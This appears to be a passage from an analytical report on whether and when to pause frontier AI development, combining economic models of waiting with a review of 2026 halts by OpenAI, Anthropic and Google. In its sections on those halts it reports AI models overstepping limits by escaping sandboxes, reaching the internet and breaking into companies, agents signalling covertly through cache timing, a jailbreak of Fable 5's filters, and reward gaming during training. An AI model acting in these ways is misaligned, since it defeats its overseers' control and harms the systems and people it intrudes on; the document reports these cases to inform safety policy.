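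The two men accept much of the case for a pause. They would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity give up control of its future. They also think competition makes shared standards necessary, and say that pausing training and testing in September hurt OpenAI. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expected monitoring and alignment to limit progress at first. Later, he said, society would have to decide how much smarter than people it wanted AI to be.

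Altman and Brockman's proposal is in one respect stricter than PauseAI's, which would allow development to resume once AI was provably safe. Proof that a system was perfectly aligned would not by itself remove the limit they propose.

In practice the proposal is much weaker. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the company's figures, which come from its internal code. The plan also relies on agreement among companies. Amodei wants the law to decide instead, and has asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times. That would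 be a short, automatic pause on one especially dangerous use, and a developer could not end it early by declaring its own safeguards adequate.

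## When waiting is worth its cost

Even a wait of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei proposes, delays some benefits, and somebody has to judge whether the added safety is worth it. The answer depends on five quantities, which stand behind most of the arguments for and against a pause:

- the benefit of a year of deployment
- the yearly risk of catastrophe without safeguards
- the share of that risk that safeguards remove
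- how much a pause would raise that share
- the risk that others add by carrying on during the pause

Nobody has good figures for these quantities, and the risk that remains when safeguards work is especially hard to measure. A worked example can still show how the quantities interact.

### A one-year pause in numbers

All the numbers in this example are an illustration and not an estimate of any real risk. Suppose that an unguarded AI system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that today's safeguards halve this to 1%. If the developer runs the system for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is:

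1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Now suppose that the developer first pauses for a year and learns how to remove 80% of the risk. The yearly risk falls to 0.4%, and the risk over ten years of deployment is:

1 − 0.996^10 ≈ 3.9%

The pause cuts the risk by about 5.6 percentage points. If other developers' work during that year adds 2 points, the net gain is about 3.6 points. In return, everyone gets the benefits a year later, which amounts to losing one year of them. If a catastrophe costs as much as C years of benefits, the pause pays when:

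0.036 × C > 1, or C > 28 years of benefits

If the developer learns nothing during the pause, the risk afterward is still 9.6%, plus any risk others have added. The pause is then never worthwhile, however bad a catastrophe would be, because it only postpones the same ten years of danger.

Others can also cancel the gain by adding risk during the pause. If they add 5.6 percentage points, the pause no longer lowers the total risk, so it isn't worthwhile however severe the catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe would destroy 100 years of benefits, the pause stops being worthwhile at about 4.6 points, because the remaining one-point reduction in risk saves an expected one year of benefits, the same amount the pause gives up.

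The table gives the number of years of benefits that a catastrophe must cost before the pause pays.

| Risk removed after the pause | Others add nothing | Others add 2 points | Others add 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (nothing learned) | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| 60% | 54 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 80% | 18 | 28 | 61 |
| 95% | 12 | 15 | 22 |

A joint halt that stopped others from adding any risk would lower the figure from 28 to 18. Competition matters most when the pause produces little new knowledge. If the pause raises the share of risk removed only from 50% to 60%, 2 points of added risk from others are enough to make it harmful.

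The example favours a pause in one important way, because it assumes that safeguards would never improve without one. If the developer deployed at once and reached the 80% level after a year of use, the ten-year risk would be:

1 − 0.99 × 0.996^9 ≈ 4.5%

The pause would then save only about 0.6 points. If others added nothing, it would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were worse than losing about 170 years of benefits, and if they added 2 points it would never be worthwhile. Someone who favours a pause therefore has to show that developers would learn things during it that they wouldn't learn in time by carrying on.

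The loss from a catastrophe, measured in years of benefits, depends on how large the benefits are. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at about 40 years. If each year of deployment makes that year of life 10% better, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be equivalent to losing 400 years of benefits, far more than the 28 needed to justify the pause. But a 3.9% chance of losing 400 years of benefits is also worse than giving up the ten years of benefits that deployment brings. On those figures, the developer should keep the system off even after the pause, until the safeguards improve further.

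### Decisions that nobody can undo

Economists worked out the value of waiting long before the dispute about AI. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development can't be undone. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the model with two periods. The planner knows the benefit of development in the first period, but not whether development will be beneficial or harmful in the second. A planner who waits until the second period can find out which it is before deciding.

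Suppose that developing now brings 10 in the first period. In the second period, it has a 70% chance of bringing 100 and a 30% chance of losing 150, for an expected value of 70 − 45 = 25. Developing now is therefore worth 35. Waiting without learning anything is worth only 25, so a planner who would learn nothing should develop now. If waiting reveals which outcome would occur, the planner can develop only if it is the gain, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70.

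The difference between 70 and 25 is the quasi-option value, the extra value that waiting has because the planner will learn something. A planner who ignores it will be too quick to develop. But quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the first period brought 50 instead of 10, developing now would be worth 75, more than the 70 from waiting. Arrow and Fisher said that irreversibility is something to weigh against the benefits, and that an irreversible action can still be right.

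The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The pause in the illustration is never worthwhile if nothing is learned from it, because the third condition is then unmet. For a choice between full development and none, *Information and the concept of option value* shows that the option value can't exceed the value of the information.

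Irreversibility matters just as much. If the planner could restore the land at no cost, developing now would be worth 80, because the planner would collect the first 10 and undo the project if the news was bad. Waiting would then have no advantage. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger before a developer publishes a model's weights, or runs a model that might escape the developer's control, than before it releases a model it can withdraw. Waiting also causes irreversible harm, because some patients die before a cure arrives.

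### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases in which only development produces it. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains oil, which strengthens the case for some development, though a few exploratory wells may be enough. Biologists, on the other hand, can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants by studying it while it stands. Which kind of learning applies is an empirical question, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning without development was often the more relevant kind.

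Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, applies the distinction to AI. He finds that when regulators can learn about harms only from real use, this generally favours faster adoption, because regulators discover harms sooner and can respond to them. The case is stronger still if society can reverse the adoption. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the harms he has in mind include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

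Gans's argument is convincing for harms of that kind. No laboratory test can show what chatbots will do to a school system, and a school that regrets adopting one can stop using it. The argument is much weaker for an irreversible catastrophe, where the first clear evidence may come too late. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself recommends limited trials, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. Some dangers also come to light without any adoption, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

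Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious result. In their model, many sectors can adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be misused, and society learns about the risk over time. In the published version, the best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. Firms left to themselves do not adopt at the best pace because they do not bear all the damage they may cause. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps but generally does not fully correct this.

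They also find that faster growth in the technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, so that a more useful system could also do more damage. The result supports something closer to pacing than to a complete halt.

Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman largely over how people learn. Testing before release lets people learn with less exposure, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) base their policy on it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that nobody knows an algorithm's cost to society, that developers and regulators have different beliefs about it, and that a trial can reduce the uncertainty. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the algorithm at once or must test it in a limited trial, called a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator uses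 the results to approve a public release or withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society.

A tax on harm does not reliably stop overconfident developers, because the regulator can't see what developers believe. Suppose an algorithm might do $1 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay for all of it. The regulator thinks the chance is 10%, and the developer thinks it is 1%. The regulator expects $100 million of damage, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million, so it will release the algorithm for a profit of $50 million. If the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, it could raise the tax to offset that optimism. Without that knowledge, a tax high enough to stop an overconfident developer could also stop a careful one with a safe product.

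This is an argument for conditional permission over both immediate release and a fixed pause, provided that trials are safe and informative. A trial of a chatbot with a few thousand users is probably both, but a trial of a model that can recognise tests and break out of its test environment may be neither.

### Growth against extinction

Unlike these models, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) deals specifically with human extinction. Jones asks when a society should continue with AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In Bostrom's summary, a planner chooses how long to run the AI, with a constant yearly risk of extinction while it runs.

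Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth once they are already well off. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds half the well-being that even unlimited wealth could add, so getting very rich brings much less benefit. Jones (2025) reports that people with γ = 1 would accept a 33% risk of extinction in exchange for the growth from AI. With γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. He argues that richer people need more years to enjoy what they have more than they need additional goods.

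People would be much less cautious if AI also brought medical progress. If it would halve death rates as well, even people with γ = 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be trading one risk of death for another and care only about the total. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether AI will mainly make people richer or keep them alive, and evidence of medical benefits should count for more than forecasts of economic growth.

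Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the possibility of a pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code that calculated the best length of pause, and with the corrected code, a pause is best for some of the settings. The conclusions of such models can depend on details that few readers will check.

Developers and governments can also spend money on reducing the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which exceeds annual GDP per capita. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even without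 counting future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In Stanford GSB (2026), he says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Such spending would weaken the case for a pause if it made safeguards improve quickly during deployment. A pause would then add little, as in the version of the illustration where it saves only 0.6 points. The spending would strengthen the case if researchers could use the money well only while capabilities stand still, because it would make a pause more productive.

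### Bostrom on superintelligence

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfied:

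(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This figure depends on medicine defeating ageing. If people could expect 60 years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the same calculation would give 33%. The calculation also values a life in proportion to its length. Bostrom later relaxes that assumption, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them.

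His next model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the starting risk and g the fraction by which it falls each year, so that at g = 10% a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year. With yearly death rates of m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows the delays the formula gives for some values.

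| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |

About 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the starting risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only half a percentage point, which doesn't justify the deaths. If the starting risk is 50%, the first year lowers it by 5 points, which clearly does. Very slow progress gives people little reason to wait, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary, so the longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress. Valuing future years less also lengthens the delay, because most of the benefits lie centuries ahead. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 8 months in the table become about 2.6 years.

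Bostrom also expects safety research to go much faster once developers have the actual system to study. He therefore tends to favour building it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends on developers being able to study the system safely before they deploy it. If the greatest danger arises during training or internal testing, the pause would come too late to prevent it.

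In another version of the model, nobody knows the starting risk, and tests give imperfect information about it. The best policy is then a form of conditional deployment, in which the developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The model treats test errors as random, so it doesn't cover a system that passes because it detects that it is being tested.

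Bostrom warns that a poorly executed pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might be unwilling to pause again when a pause would help more, and an exemption for national security could push work into military projects with less oversight. In the illustration, these effects would count as added risk. The researcher Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

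### Disagreements about numbers and about values

Many of the disagreements are about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how quickly safeguards improve with and without a pause, how much risk rivals would add, and how many lives better medicine would save. Evidence could narrow these disagreements, though some of it may arrive too late to help. Two people who want the same things can come to opposite conclusions if one expects a pause to raise the share of risk removed from 50% to 80% and the other expects it to reach only 55%.

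How much weight to give future generations is a question of values, and it can change the answer more than any plausible change in the numbers. Suppose humanity could have a million good years ahead if it avoids extinction. For someone who counts all those years equally, a one-year delay gives up a millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in a million. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only living people, a further year of delay has to lower the risk by roughly 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, about 20,000 times as much.

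Even someone who gives future people full weight should not wait forever, because other disasters could end humanity in the meantime. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, waiting should end once the yearly improvement in AI safety is no greater than the risk from those disasters. Bostrom left this concern for future people out of his own calculations, but he stresses in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it could affect which timing is best overall.

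Jones's γ is partly an empirical matter, since economists can study the risks people take for money, but people's choices about salaries and insurance may be a poor guide to how much risk a society should take with its survival. People alive today also have conflicting interests. An 80-year-old with heart disease has little time to wait for a safer launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has decades, so they could want different launch dates even if they agreed on every probability.

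## What developers did when their own conditions applied

The losses from waiting also affect whether a developer keeps a promise to wait. A company benefits as soon as it promises to stop, because the promise reassures customers and attracts staff who care about safety. It loses something only when it has to stop, and by then it may have a valuable model and rivals close behind.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its promise to halt will ever apply, and expects a halt to cost $100 million. The expected cost of the promise is $10 million, which a better reputation may easily repay. Three years later the promise does apply, and the company has grown so much that a halt would cost $2 billion. It already has the reputation, so its main reason to keep the promise is the damage that breaking it would do. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best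 at the start is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

A company can get out of its promise without openly breaking it. It can withdraw the promise early, move the threshold, or avoid declaring that a model has reached it.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a promise much less demanding than a halt. It would define its fourth AI safety level, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully keeping this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the original promise had also covered tests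 to warn that a model was approaching them.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor. Under the new policy, the company promises delays only for automated AI research, with exceptions for competition.

PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company no longer saw the sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it operated under a policy that didn't allow a rival's dangerous model as an excuse. By 2026 the company was also closer to having to act on its pledge. The month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold.

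GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason Anthropic removed the pause requirement. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk. This problem is real, but it affects any rule that requires a company to pause based on its own finding. Anthropic could have kept the requirement and let someone else decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

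Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he never relied on the commitments being unbreakable. He hoped voluntary practices would become the minimum for regulation if governments were willing to regulate, and would at least exist if governments were not. He thinks testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards has significantly affected companies. In his view, neither if-then commitments nor campaigns for an immediate pause were going to produce a pause in the current political climate.

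Some critics answer that people would have achieved more by campaigning for direct regulation than by working on these policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model once someone else has released one. He asks why anyone else should make that commitment if Anthropic can't. He reports that many people now expect the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

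Karnofsky's defence is convincing about testing and safeguards. His concession about halts is a large one, because Hubinger had recommended responsible scaling policies in 2023 as the realistic way to get a pause.

### How firmly the frameworks require a halt

Anthropic's pledge was unusually firm for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

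Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. An outsider reading such a framework can't predict when the company would pause development, or tell afterwards whether it should have done so.

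The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding. Campos, who criticized responsible scaling policies in 2023, co-wrote the study, and its criteria follow a risk management framework he helped write. The scores measure companies' written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company practices more broadly, using 33 indicators, but Stelling and colleagues examine the frameworks in more detail. Anthropic received its 34% before it withdrew the pledge.

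### The halts of 2026

Companies did stop or delay work several times in 2026. The table lists the main cases in rough order.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Restart condition | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | The model's skill at cyberattack | General release | February to June | Apparently stronger filters, which arrived with Fable 5 | Anthropic, after outside red teaming |
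| Anthropic, spring freeze | Flawed training tasks | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | New certification for every repaired task | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | A government order, after a report of a way past the filters | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5 | Government approval | US government |
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face incident, then signs that Astra was Critical | Research runs with code or internet tools; reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning, longer for some work | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
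| Anthropic, summer | Intrusions by its models during tests | Cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Live monitoring and rules for outside testers | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Security repairs and an end to live internet access in training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release | No end date | None announced | OpenAI |
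| Anthropic, next model | No incident | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, newer models | Inadequate detection of misuse | General release of some models | No end date | Better detection and prevention | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, waiting period | A new model that advances the frontier | Its use in research on more capable successors | 14 days | None, since the period simply ends | Anthropic |

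Fable 5 was the only case in which outsiders made the final decision on restarting. In the other cases, the developer decided when it had done enough, even where outsiders had tested some of its work.

### OpenAI's summer halt

OpenAI had already paused internal use of a long-running model after it repeatedly looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them to GitHub. According to OpenAI, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could upload its work.

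The Hugging Face incident led to a much wider halt. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume.

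In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company continued evaluations and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The incident seems to have mattered more at first, since OpenAI shut down the container service 18 days before it determined, on 7 August, that Astra might be Critical. When work resumed, the threshold led OpenAI to apply its strictest security rules to Astra and require monitoring whenever the model used tools.

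OpenAI later presented the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop when it can't sufficiently safeguard a system. This fairly describes what it did after the attack. But the commitment depends on the company finding a risk unacceptable, and OpenAI made that finding only after its agents had broken into another company.

OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting, but it did not publish a measurable condition, such as a maximum failure rate or a minimum test score. METR and Redwood Research were reviewing its monitoring at the time, but nobody outside the company had to approve the restart.

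### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The breach almost certainly happened on 20 September, although NDTV's syndicated report, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, gives 2 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts its start on 20 September. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, so it is very unlikely that the company waited 18 days to pause.

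During the halt, agents that OpenAI set to attack its own research environments found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's settings. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in a processor's cache timing, without a network connection or shared files.

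OpenAI patched the flaws it found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training without live internet access. Models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That claim does not cover routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

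An incident clearly caused this halt, but the restart came closer to conditional deployment than the August restart did. During the halt, OpenAI looked for weaknesses, repaired those it found, and removed a kind of access it no longer considered safe, though it still judged the repairs itself.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Conditional deployment requires a developer to withhold a finished model that behaves badly. The halt is OpenAI's clearest example of such a decision in 2026, because no reported attack by the model forced the company to act.

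The recent incidents may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI had stopped its training runs eight days earlier, so releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend. The company kept developing the Astra line and later published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving one version was therefore a much smaller sacrifice than halting development would have been.

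### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

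The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the report did not reveal any unusual danger. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

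The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's own conditions played no part in starting this halt. Before the launch, the company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters, and Anthropic considered the filters good enough. The government disagreed and could enforce its view. Government enforcement avoids the commitment problem because the company losing money could not end the halt early.

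The case also shows the risk of giving an outsider that power without a clear rule. If Anthropic's tests are right, customers lost access for 19 days over an ability they could get from weaker models. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticised the policymaking as ad hoc, according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A government that adopted such a scale could say in advance what score would justify a suspension.

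### Anthropic's halts in spring and summer

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In April it announced that it would not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reports. Amodei later wrote that holding the model back had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's current thresholds do not cover cyberattacks, so it appears to have made this decision outside its formal rules. The decision came soon after the company had withdrawn its pledge.

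That spring Anthropic also had trouble with its training tasks. In February it had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, such as writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. By April the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing.

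Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewards that a model could get by cheating. The freeze worked much like a conditional rule, because a flagged task could return to training only after it had been repaired and had passed a new review. Anthropic imposed the freeze before any of its models was known to have broken into a real company.

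Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the flawed tasks to see what effect they could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automatic grader. None of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment supports the decision to freeze the tasks, but it can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because the company concentrated many flawed tasks in one model's training.

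The freeze did not prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which three Claude models accessed real computer systems without authorisation during evaluations. An outside tester had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning.

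Anthropic restarted the evaluations after adding a classifier that blocks escape attempts. Outside testers now have to confirm that each sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some tasks were still waiting for human review or a better classifier.

The incident caused this halt. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so a rule that stops a model when tests reveal a danger would not have caused the halt sooner. Anthropic has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a badly configured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

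### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

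Smaller research projects continue. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people from other work to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Anthropic has also held back general releases of advanced models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on new advanced models in general, while Business Today says it covers only some of them. The narrower account is more likely, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

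Tech Trenches, a blog that is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or can check the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its security is ready. But the blog also points to good evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it told investors in a legal filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in that filing could have brought legal penalties.

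It is harder to judge how much the delay sets Anthropic back. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, six weeks without any progress would lose about as much improvement as 12 weeks would have the year before. The real loss is smaller, because much of the company's research continues. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

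No published threshold or other formal duty required Anthropic to delay, so the delay is evidence against the forecast that the company would never let safety interfere with its plans. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop for as long as a serious problem required, because six weeks is short and the company can end the delay when it likes.

The rule for the 14-day waiting period is more definite. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work may begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. Because the wait starts automatically, nobody has to declare a model dangerous first, which removes the incentive to avoid such a finding. Anthropic still decides which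 models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. If it finds a problem during the two weeks, the rule by itself does not keep the model out of research any longer.

### Google keeps releasing

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly opinionated account. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. That month Google also disclosed, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

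Google's frequent releases don't show whether it delayed any work internally. Its leaders' best-known reason for not slowing down is that no AI company could do so by itself without help from regulators, as the chief executive of Google DeepMind suggested around February, according to Semafor. Amodei expressed similar concerns at the time. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped or delayed important work for weeks without waiting for rivals to do the same, and both are still among the leading developers. Google's argument is therefore a weak reason not to delay for a few weeks, but no leading developer has tested it by halting work for a year.

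## Conditions set by law

A company that will slow down only when its rivals do needs a law that binds all of them. Governments have four main tools: they can make developers publish a safety policy, make them submit to audits, give officials the power to stop a system, or forbid release without a licence. Only a licence makes a developer wait for approval, while the other three let it proceed until somebody objects. As of early December 2026, no American proposal to license frontier models had become law.

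### Four legal tools

Where the law makes release conditional on publishing a safety policy, a developer can comply by publishing a weak policy and following it, however dangerous its model is. Publication can still help, because critics, customers and courts can compare what the developer does with what it promised.

An audit checks whether promises about a system are true, but a bad result doesn't restrict the system's use unless the law attaches a consequence to it. Since 2023, for example, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The rule sets no passing score, so an employer with a recent audit may keep using a tool that did poorly, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

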